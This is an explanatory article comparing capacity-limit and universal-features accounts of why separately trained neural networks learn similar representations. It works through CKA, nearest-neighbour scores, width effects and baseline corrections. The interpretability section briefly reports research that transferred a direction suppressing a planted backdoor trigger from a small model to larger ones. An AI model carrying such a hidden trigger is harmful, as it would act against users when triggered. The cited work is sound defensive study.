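# Similar representations in neural networks: capacity limits or universal features?

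## What is being compared, and the two explanations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input. Training adjusts the connections between units to improve the outputs, but does not specify what the representations should look like. Yet separately trained networks often represent the same inputs in similar ways, in that inputs with nearby representations in one network tend to have nearby representations in another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of this similarity across random starting points, layer sizes, network designs and training datasets, and even between image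 and text networks.

Researchers disagree about why neural networks learn similar representations. One explanation is that small networks have room only for what their task requires, so they end up alike. The other is that the data and task determine a common set of features, which any good enough network finds. Both are claims about how similar two representations are, so evaluating them depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

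### The matrix of activations

Running n inputs through a network and recording the output of one layer with d units gives a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this matrix. A second network, run on the same inputs, gives a matrix with the same number of rows but perhaps a different number of columns. Two networks can reach the same answers through quite different representations, so comparing their final answers, though simpler, would not show whether their representations are similar.

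The obvious method, comparing column 1 with column 1, fails because the order of units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes. One alternative is to match units by their activations. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting values. The four were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). They then paired each unit with the unit in another copy whose activations correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some units had no single counterpart. Li and colleagues also suspected that two networks sometimes represent the same information with different numbers of units. If one network uses six units for variation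 among human faces and the other uses five, a strict one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner.

Individual units have some shared meaning across convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) found that one-to-one matches between units in these networks beat chance. Randomly rotating one network's activations, which mixes its units together, usually made the match worse. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best score of any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58. But allowing a rotation before comparing gave much better agreement than pairing units, and vision transformers, a newer design, showed no comparable sign that particular units matter. A measure meant to work across designs therefore has to tolerate rotation.

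### Centred kernel alignment, worked by hand

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* by comparing pairs of inputs instead of pairs of units. Their score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two layers match in which inputs they represent as similar. The usual version, linear CKA, takes three steps, which can be shown with a toy example of four inputs and two units per network.

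| Input | Network A, raw | Network A, centred | Network B, raw | Network B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (3, 1) |
| dog | (5, 1) | (2, −1) | (4, 6) | (1, 3) |
| car | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) | (−3, −1) |
| truck | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) |

*Centring the activations* means subtracting from each unit its average over the inputs, which is 3 and 2 for network A and 3 and 3 for network B. Without this step, a constant that every input shares would make all pairs look alike. Centring matters for other measures too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that centring and then renormalising raised the measured alignment for nearly all the pairs of models and measures tested.

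For each network, CKA forms a Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. For cat and dog in network A, the entry is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3. Cat's row, against cat, dog, car and truck, is 5, 3, −3, −5 in network A and 10, 6, −10, −6 in network B. For n inputs, the table is n × n regardless of how many units the layer has, so CKA can compare layers of different widths.

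*Take the normalised inner product.* Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up. Cat's row gives 50 + 18 + 30 + 30 = 128, the other three rows give the same, and the total is 512. Then divide by the size of each table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries: √272 for network A and √1088 for network B, whose product is 544. The score is 512/544, or about 0.94. With K and L for the Gram matrices of the centred activations,

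CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Networks A and B share only one of their two distinctions, despite their high score of 0.94. Both separate animals from vehicles, network A with one unit and network B with the sum of its two units. Their other distinctions are unrelated. Network A's second unit separates the small things (cat, car) from the large ones (dog, truck), while the difference between network B's units groups cat with truck and dog with car.

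The reason for the high score becomes visible once one rewrites CKA in terms of principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary, in order of how much they vary. Let λᵢ be the strength (the total squared variation) of component i in the first network and uᵢ its pattern across the inputs, scaled to length one; let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ² ).

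CKA adds up the squared overlap of every pair of components, weighting each pair by the product of its two strengths. In the toy case, the animal–vehicle component has strength 16 in network A and 32 in network B, and the leftover components have strengths 4 and 8. Only the animal–vehicle components overlap, and they contribute 16 × 32 = 512. If every component counted equally, the score would be 0.5. A high CKA score is therefore evidence that the networks agree on the components with the most variance, but they could still disagree completely on the small ones. Private features, those that one trained network has and an independently trained one lacks, can be in the small components while barely affecting the score.

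CKA doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated, reflected or all multiplied by the same number, or when its units are reordered. For example, replacing network B's two units with their sum and difference leaves the score at 0.94. Stretching one direction relative to the others does change the score. If network A's second unit responded four times as strongly, the score would drop to 0.24, even though the next layer could undo the stretch by dividing by four. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations, including stretching, gives the same score to all representations of full rank once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. They also tested how often the layer rated most similar in another network was the one in the same position, using ten networks of identical design. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3%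 of the time. Variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older family of measures, did so at most 15.1% of the time.

### Nearest neighbours as an alternative

The main alternative to CKA is mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), which finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each of the two representations. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used mKNN in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* with k = 10 on 1,000 images, where two unrelated representations would score about 0.01.

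Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, and then switched to mKNN. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also requires two models to agree on exactly how different two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason to want a local measure, but they chose it after seeing the CKA results. The toy networks show how much the result can depend on how local the measure is. With k = 1 they agree perfectly, because cat's nearest neighbour is dog in both and car's is truck. With k = 2 they agree on only half the neighbours, because the second neighbour depends on the distinction they do not share.

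### Width, capacity and seed

The width of a layer is its number of units or, in a convolutional network, its number of channels. A channel is one filter's responses across the whole image. Capacity is how much a network can represent. The seed is the random starting point of a training run, so two seeds give two independently trained networks, like the four copies Li and colleagues used.

The useful notion in the dispute about similarity is relative capacity, which is capacity compared with the size and difficulty of the training task. A network with ample capacity for telling ten digits apart may have little to spare when distinguishing a thousand kinds of object. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize this in *Contravariance Theory*. They define m as the smallest number of units whose nonlinear response a layer must use for the network to solve the task to a given accuracy, and compare it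 with the layer's width d. If two networks already agree, up to a linear map, in two adjacent layers, then under some technical conditions at least a share m/d of the units in the earlier layer must match one to one. This guarantee is strong when the task needs nearly every unit, but very weak when the layer is far wider than the task requires.

Because m is a minimum over all the networks that could solve the task, people can't compute it for realistic tasks. They use proxies instead, which can rank the same models differently. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, has about 133 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), roughly sixteen times as many as DenseNet-121, which has about 8 million. But DenseNet-121 is wider at the end of its convolutional part, with 1,024 channels compared with 512 in VGG-11.

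Effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of a layer's variation, can differ again. A common formula divides the square of the summed component strengths by the sum of their squares, which for toy network A gives 20²/272, or about 1.5 out of 2. Kornblith and colleagues studied a 64-unit layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that two networks trained from different random seeds shared only about ten dimensions. Width also doesn't cap the number of features, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions (superposition). A claim that "small" networks agree more is hard to assess without knowing which of these quantities was small.

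### The capacity-limit explanation

On this view, networks are alike because they lack the capacity to represent anything beyond what the task demands. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, by the winners of a 2026 contest to pick the most similar vision models from a fixed list, proposes that lightweight models have so little capacity that they are "forced into similar solutions", while vision transformers have enough to diverge. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper on the same contest, calls this "capacity-forced convergence" and says that networks with no room for idiosyncrasy keep only the signal about categories that any competent classifier has to produce. The argument also requires a premise that its proponents mostly leave unstated, that networks fill spare capacity with features that differ from seed to seed. A wide layer could instead leave that capacity unused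 or fill it with more copies of the same features.

### The universal-features explanation

In this explanation, the data and task determine which features any good network learns, and size helps networks learn them. Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this. The first, which they call the capacity hypothesis, is that if one representation is best for a given training objective, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, whereas small models may each learn a different approximation. The second is that training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. The third is simplicity bias. A billion-parameter model has the spare capacity to learn something needlessly complicated that other models don't share, but training favours simple fits, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that it does so more strongly as models grow.

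A bolder thesis is that networks converge on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The universal-features explanation does not require this. It would also hold if every network converged on the same quirks of the same dataset.

Both explanations can draw on what Cao and Yamins called the contravariance principle, which holds that for a network of a given size, a harder task leaves fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues cite it in support of universal convergence, while the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi apply it to networks with almost no spare units. The explanations differ on what happens when the task stays the same and the network gets wider, which the principle does not determine.

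### Similarity from the measure, the inputs or the architecture

The measure itself can also produce a high score, for reasons that have little to do with either explanation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider layers raise CKA even between unrelated representations. They also show that most of the trend towards convergence in global measures disappears after a correction for chance, while agreement on which inputs are neighbours remains. Researchers still debate what sort of agreement survives. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that alignment between language and vision models generally rises with capacity, both for local neighbourhoods and for a more global structure, a tree that links all the inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that about 88% of the tree links that two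 models share are links between nearest neighbours, so the apparently global result mostly repeats the local one.

The choice of inputs can also produce a high score. *Dogs aren’t Cars* points out that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and that agreement about categories dominates when the test images span many categories. In the toy example, the entire numerator comes from the split between animals and vehicles. Two networks trained to tell animals from vehicles will both make that split, so a high score on such inputs may show only that both have learnt the task.

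Finally, networks may develop similar representations because they share an architecture. Kapoor and colleagues followed pairs of networks through training and found that nearly all of their eventual alignment appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before accuracy levelled off. They attributed this to the statistics of the inputs and the built-in biases of the architecture, not to the final solution of the task. The timing is evidence against the final solution as the cause, but it is weaker evidence against task learning in general, since a network learns a lot from the well over a million labelled images in one epoch of ImageNet. Architecture alone is also not enough to explain the similarity, at least in the networks Kornblith and colleagues studied, where trained networks resembled each other far more than they resembled untrained ones. A defender of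 universal features could also reasonably claim the statistics of the inputs as part of their own explanation.

### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes internally. The work is laborious, and researchers often do it on one network, frequently a small one, in the hope that the findings carry over to others. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) bases a policy proposal on that hope. It proposes that laboratories releasing a frontier model also publish a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, so that outsiders can do safety research on the analog and transfer the results to the larger model. Part of the case for this is that representations converge as models scale.

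If universal features explain the similarity, that reasoning is broadly sound, and a feature from a small model should usually have a counterpart in a large one. If limited capacity explains it, findings from small networks should apply to other small networks, but a large one may contain much that no small one has. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite direct evidence of transfer. Researchers found a direction in the activations of a model with half a billion parameters that suppressed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. When they translated it into models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. This result is encouraging, but the translation relied on a separately trained mapping and concerned a behaviour already known to exist in the small model. It doesn't show what a large model might represent that the small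 one does not.

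## What each explanation predicts as networks grow wider

In a width sweep, researchers train one architecture at several widths, with several seeds at each width and everything else held fixed. Given some further assumptions, similarity between networks trained from different seeds should fall as width increases if limited capacity causes it, and rise or stay flat if universal features do.

### Premises and predictions of the capacity-limit explanation

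The capacity-limit explanation needs three premises:

1. Every network that performs the task must have certain features, and these are the same in every network.
2. A network with room to spare fills it with further features.
3. Which further features it learns depends on the seed.

Together these claims imply that networks trained from different seeds become less similar as width grows on a fixed task, because the required features stay the same while the features that extra width adds differ from seed to seed. Small networks should be similar even across architectures, since they have room for little beyond the required features. Giving networks of the same width a harder task should make them more similar again, because it uses up their spare capacity.

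Wide networks can compute the same function with different representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and separates essential features, which the network's function requires, from auxiliary ones, which have no net effect on the output. For example, adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero alters the Gram matrix but leaves every output unchanged. A wider layer has room for more such units. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the paper proves that the range of possible correlations between the Gram matrix and a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a maximum, even though the network's function stays the same.

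With 100 test inputs that each have many more than 100 dimensions, a layer typically needs at most 4,949 units beyond the minimum for its function. Its weights can then be chosen to bring the correlation with any reference as close as desired to either 1 or −1.

But this only shows which representations are possible. Training might never produce the extreme ones, so the second and third premises need evidence from trained networks. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) offers some support for the second. It reports that the hidden layers of wide networks contain interpretable information about the inputs that appears to be missing from narrow networks with the same test accuracy. Two wide networks could still have the same extra information, which would make the third premise false.

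Limited capacity makes networks agree only if the smallest solutions resemble one another, and they don't always. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two units is the minimum needed to solve it, yet training found six solutions in two families, and Gram matrices from different families were almost uncorrelated. XOR is a tiny problem, though, and realistic tasks may constrain networks more.

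Yamins and Nayebi's theorem illustrates how width and task difficulty might trade off. If two networks already agree up to a linear map and the task needs 100 of a layer's 200 units, the theorem guarantees that at least half the units match. Widening the layer to 800 units for the same task lowers the guarantee to an eighth. A harder task that needs all 200 units in the original layer raises it to 100%. These are minimums, so agreement in the wide layer could be much higher than an eighth.

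The prediction about harder tasks also depends on keeping width fixed. Theiss and colleagues point out that people tend to use larger models for more complex tasks. In that case, capacity relative to the task's demands may not fall, and the range of possible solutions may not narrow.

### The argument for universal features

Huh and colleagues base their argument on what training optimises. In simplified form, training looks for

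f* = the f in F that minimises [average of L(f, x) over the training data + R(f)].

Here F is the set of functions the network can express, L is the loss (a measure of error), and R is any preference for simpler functions. The three hypotheses concern the data and tasks, F, and R.

*Many tasks.* Adding tasks can narrow the set of representations that work but never widen it, because a representation that works for ten tasks also works for any five of them. Huh and colleagues regard ordinary language-model training as training on many tasks, since predicting varied text amounts to a diverse set of tasks. This is a reason to expect convergence from broader training, but it gives no prediction for a width sweep, where the data and task stay the same.

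Under the capacity explanation, only large networks can express the best representation. Given enough data and successful optimisation, similarity should therefore rise with width and level off once the networks are large enough to express it.

This step has a gap. A larger F contains the best function, but a wider network also has more ways to compute that function internally. The results of Theiss and colleagues imply that two networks could perform equally perfectly and still have very different representations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks computing the same function on the training data may not share a representation, and they rely on the third hypothesis to address this.

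*Simplicity.* A strong enough bias towards simple fits would close the gap, since a large network would seldom learn the complicated solutions it could express. Some training methods penalise complexity explicitly. Weight decay, for example, discourages large weights. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks are biased towards simple fits even without such penalties.

Theiss and colleagues work out a precise version of this idea. They select the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those of a given width that compute the same function. Auxiliary features disappear because they increase this sum without contributing to the output. Each essential feature then affects the Gram matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, the Gram matrix is the same at every width above a minimum.

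This supports a flat curve more than a rising one, and assumes the networks already compute the same function. Real training with weight decay also may not reach the smallest possible weights. But other pressures might have a similar effect. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) found that networks whose function survives noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations and must use task-specific ones.

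The universal-features explanation also predicts that the features a wider network adds will match between seeds. This follows most simply if the same ranking of features by usefulness applies to every network. A narrow network learns the features at the top of the ranking, and a wider one learns those and more below them, so the narrow network's features are a subset of the wide one's. The capacity hypothesis alone doesn't imply such a ranking. If small networks learn different approximations, a narrow network might have distorted versions of the wide network's features.

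A rise in similarity with width would not establish that the data determine the features, because the starting weights could also explain it. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) found that larger networks converged to more similar solutions, and suggests an explanation based on the "lottery ticket" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a smaller network with lucky initial values. If they are also more likely to contain the *same* lucky subnetwork, they should end up more alike.

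### Two opposite uses of "capacity"

The capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues predicts that larger models converge more, whereas the capacity-limit explanation predicts that they converge less. Huh and colleagues assume that small networks have too little capacity to reach the best solution and fall short of it in different ways. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* proposes the capacity-limit explanation, in which a small network can do the task but has no room for anything else.

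Both explanations could be true at different widths. Very narrow networks might have dissimilar representations because each fails in a different way. Networks just wide enough for the task might have very similar representations, and wider ones might become less similar as each learns features the others lack. Similarity would then rise with width and later fall. An experiment that tested only widths below the peak would seem to support universal features, and one that started at the peak would seem to support capacity limits.

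The two ideas can reinforce each other, because limited resources may make universal features easier to see. Huh and colleagues worry that special-purpose systems may not converge, because they can use shortcuts, and that this will matter more if energy or computing power becomes scarce. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that scarcity could help if the tasks are diverse enough to cover the structure of the data. A limit on energy may then remove superfluous activity and leave the features that every network needs.

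### Other mixed forms

A fall followed by a rise is also possible. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived one for linear networks trained on noisy data. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the ratio of signal to noise. The correlation between what two networks learn is

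ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

With S = 10, the correlation is 0.91 at α = 2. As data become scarcer, and relative capacity therefore grows, the correlation drops to zero at α = 1. It recovers to 0.54 at α = 0.75, then falls to 0.22 at α = 0.25.

Similarity is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. Fitting the noise in the training data there takes extreme weights, which differ between networks because the noise in their data differs. Umar and Laio found a similar dip in nonlinear networks, including ones trained on real classification data.

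How far this carries over to a width sweep is uncertain. Umar and Laio varied the amount of data, and in their linear network extra hidden units would not move the threshold. In nonlinear networks the threshold can depend on width, so a sweep might cross it. Umar and Laio also trained their networks on data with different noise, whereas two seeds trained on identical data share the same noise, which could make the dip shallower.

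Another possibility is that the shared part grows, but more slowly than the network. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, model a network as having a limited budget for giving features their own clean units. They assume that the feature ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and that making an already clean feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. Under the best allocation, the budget goes to the most important features, and the number that get a clean unit grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units, N.

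Dravid and colleagues identify such units by finding pairs, one in each of two networks, that are each other's closest match. The number of pairs grew with network size with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched fraction falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Supporters of universal features could cite the growing number, and supporters of capacity limits could cite the shrinking fraction. But the fraction is weak evidence for private features, because in the model the unmatched units mix several features in ways that differ between networks, while the underlying features are common to all of them.

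How much networks share may also vary by layer. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) studied block structure, a long run of near-identical layers that appears in networks large relative to their training data. A single strong component dominates these layers and differs between random seeds, while layers outside the block remain fairly similar across seeds. So one network can fit the capacity-limit prediction in some layers and the universal-features prediction in others.

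### Why a CKA curve cannot decide

Even a clean curve of CKA against width would leave the main question open, because CKA gives so little weight to weak components. Take two networks that share k directions of variance 1. Each also has m private directions of variance e, and all of these directions are mutually orthogonal over the test inputs. In the principal-component formula for CKA, only the k shared directions overlap, and each adds 1 × 1 to the numerator. The squared strengths in each network sum to k + me², so

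CKA = k / (k + me²).

The private directions' share of the variance is me / (k + me), which depends on e, whereas CKA depends on e². With ten shared directions, this gives:

| Private directions (m) | Variance of each (e) | Private share of variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 67% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 83% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.09 |

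With 100 private directions of variance 0.1, half of each network's variance is private and CKA is still 0.91. If widening the network quadruples the number of private directions and halves the variance of each, the private share rises to two thirds and CKA stays at 0.91. With 10,000 private directions of variance 0.005, CKA rises to 0.98 even though 83% of the variance is now private. CKA can therefore rise with width even when private features grow as the capacity-limit explanation predicts.

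CKA can also be low when the networks share most of their directions. If each network has one private direction of variance 10, they share ten of their eleven directions, but their CKA is only 0.09. Block structure resembles this case, so a fall in CKA may reflect a single strong component rather than many private features.

Keeping all the directions orthogonal with m = 1,000 takes at least 2,011 inputs. If a real measurement uses fewer inputs, the two networks' private directions must overlap, which raises CKA. This is related to the effect Gröger and colleagues identified, in which wider layers score higher even when they are unrelated.

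Nearest-neighbour scores may be similarly insensitive to many weak private directions. If the activations along each direction are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between the two networks' squared distances is also k / (k + me²). Together, these directions add nearly the same amount to every distance, so they change the order of neighbours less than their total variance would suggest.

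The two explanations are easier to tell apart by checking whether the features that extra width adds match between seeds. Both predict that a wide network will contain most of a narrow one's features, and both are consistent with a harder task increasing agreement, so those results would be less informative.

| Observation | Capacity limits | Universal features | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between seeds as width grows, task fixed | Falls | Rises or levels off | May rise then fall, or fall then rise |
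| Features added by extra width | Private | Match between seeds | Some match, perhaps a shrinking fraction |
| Narrow network compared with a wide one | Wide one also has the features the task requires | Narrow one has part of what the wide one has | Wide one has the shared part and more |
| Small networks of different architectures | Agree closely | Agree no more than large ones, and perhaps less | Agree most when just large enough for the task |
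| Harder task at the same width | Agreement returns | Agreement rises if the network can still learn the task well | Depends on how much spare capacity remains |

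## How width alone changes similarity scores

Ordinary CKA gives wider layers higher scores even when they are unrelated, so a rise in CKA with width may not mean that the networks' representations are more similar. Interpreting the rise requires a null baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get by chance.

### The null baseline of CKA

Take two layers of d units each and record their activations for n inputs. Suppose every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the layers are unrelated. CKA compares their Gram matrices, which contain two kinds of entry:

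- A diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, a sum of d squares. It averages d in both networks.
- An off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different inputs, a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive. It averages 0, and its square averages d.

To get the numerator of CKA, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up. The n diagonal entries contribute about d × d each, or nd² in total. The off-diagonal products cancel out on average, because the networks are unrelated. For the denominator, the squared entries of one table sum to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d off it, which makes nd(n + d). The other table has the same size, so

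CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

For layers of unequal widths d₁ and d₂, the same steps give the square root of d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives the same formula, except with n + 1 in place of n.

In a very wide layer, the representations of random inputs have nearly equal lengths and nearly zero inner products with one another. Two such layers match only in that each input resembles itself and no other, but this still raises their CKA score. The whole score comes from the diagonals of the layers' inner-product matrices, where each input is compared with itself.

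Width also inflates the scores of layers that do share something. Gröger and colleagues proved that if two partly related layers have normally distributed activations and the number of inputs is fixed, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever its true value (the value with unlimited inputs). Adding a shared signal to the calculation above gives

measured CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) × true CKA, where c = d / (n + d).

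The baseline of mKNN, by contrast, doesn't depend on width. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbours, and mKNN lists the k nearest in each network, where the researcher chooses k. If the networks are unrelated, any neighbour on the first list has a k / (n − 1) chance of being on the second, so that is also the expected score.

| Width (d) | CKA baseline, 1,024 inputs | Measured CKA if the true value is 0.25, 1,024 inputs | CKA baseline, 10,000 inputs | mKNN baseline, k = 10, 1,024 inputs |
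|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The CKA baseline falls slowly as inputs are added. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 inputs per unit, or 19,456 inputs for a layer of 1,024 units. A stable score can still be biased. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA barely varied over 500 random subsets of 10,000 images, but every subset was the same size and so had the same baseline.

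### Real layers are less random

The units of a real layer are correlated, which lowers the baseline. For correlated normal activations, the baseline is D / (n + D), where n is the number of inputs and D is the layer's effective dimension. With 1,024 inputs, a layer of 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of about 0.05, compared with 0.80 if its units were uncorrelated. The effect of width therefore depends on how much the effective dimension grows with it.

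The evidence is mixed on whether width alone raises similarity scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* warns that intuitions based on independent activations may not apply to real representations, which are highly structured. Across 30 models, the inner products between different inputs' embeddings did not shrink as the number of dimensions grew, as they would if wider layers behaved more like random ones. The paper offers another reason for wide models to score higher on CKA. With more dimensions, a layer can place the directions for different features closer to right angles, so the features interfere less and the inner products reflect shared features more accurately. Some of the rise in CKA with width would then reflect real similarity.

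Gröger and colleagues, however, found that width affects the baseline in real networks. They took two families of vision transformers, each containing models that differ only in width, ran them on the same 1,024 images, and measured the similarity scores of pairs with the images mismatched. These chance scores rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88). Both effects could be present at once, so measuring the baseline for each pair of layers is safer than assuming a formula.

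Where the bias exists, it raises the scores of wide networks and so favours the universal-features explanation. A rise in ordinary CKA with width is therefore weak evidence for universal features. A fall is harder to dismiss because correcting for the bias would make it steeper, although a single strong component that differs between seeds could still cause it.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it. Kornblith and colleagues described this correction in an updated version of their paper, drawing on earlier work in statistics. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and then centres the remaining entries again:

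ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Here aᵢⱼ is the entry for inputs i and j, rᵢ is the sum of row i without its diagonal entry, and T is the sum of the whole table. The last step is the normalised inner product, as before.

In the toy example with four inputs, cat's row in network A was 5, 3, −3, −5. Setting the diagonal to zero changes it to 0, 3, −3, −5, and every row then sums to −5. The correction adds 2.5 + 2.5 − 20/6, or 1.67, to each off-diagonal entry, so cat's row becomes 0, 4.67, −1.33, −3.33. In network B, it becomes 0, 9.33, −6.67, −2.67. The score falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

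Debiased CKA averages about zero for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with other random tables of between 10 and 250,000 units. The formula for unequal widths predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Murphy and colleagues observed such a rise, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

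They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when random numbers replaced the brain data. Shuffling the real recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, barely lowered the score. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and showed no alignment for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields. The MRI comparison used only 720 pictures, so small samples can make real activations look similar too.

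The correction applies only to CKA and to one pair of layers at a time, so studies that search many layers for the best match need a further correction.

### The measured rise with capability

Huh and colleagues reported the best-known evidence that similarity increases as models improve. They compared 78 vision models by mKNN on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 other image tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved fewer.

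This trend follows the models' competence and only partly their size. Of the 78 models, 49 were ResNet-18s, which share an architecture and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Differences among those 49 therefore provide little evidence about the effect of width.

Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models their captions. For each pair of models, they computed mKNN between every layer of one and every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better language models matched vision models more closely, in a roughly linear relationship, and better vision models matched language models more closely. The highest scores were about 0.16, far above the baseline of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between these scores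 and 1 was noise or a major difference between the models.

### Calibration by shuffling

Choosing the pair of layers with the highest score introduces a second bias, which Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. With more pairs, the highest score is more likely to be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that, for M pairs, chance raises the expected maximum by at most a constant multiple of σ√(log M), where σ describes how much chance scores vary. This bound grows slowly, but larger models are often both deeper and wider, so the two biases tend to add up. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA score was clearly greater for 128-layer networks than for two-layer ones.

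Their remedy for both biases estimates the null baseline from the data:

1. Compute the similarity score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one representation, so that cat in one network might go with truck in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold t. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
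4. Calculate the calibrated score, (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

Shuffling preserves each network's geometry, including its width and effective dimension, and destroys only the matching of inputs between networks. If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the researcher must apply each shuffle to every layer of the network and compare the highest true score with the highest score from each shuffle.

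Suppose two narrow networks have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52, while two wider networks have a CKA of 0.84 and a threshold of 0.81. The calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, for the narrow pair and (0.84 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or 0.16, for the wider pair. The wider pair looks much more similar by ordinary CKA, but the calibrated scores are almost the same.

Estimating the true CKA requires dividing by 1 − t as well as subtracting the threshold t. In the normal model above, measured CKA is c + (1 − c) times the true value, so the calibrated score is close to the true one when t is close to c. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, a threshold of 0.5 turns a measured 0.625 into (0.625 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.25, while subtraction alone would give 0.125.

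### The 204 pairs of language and vision models

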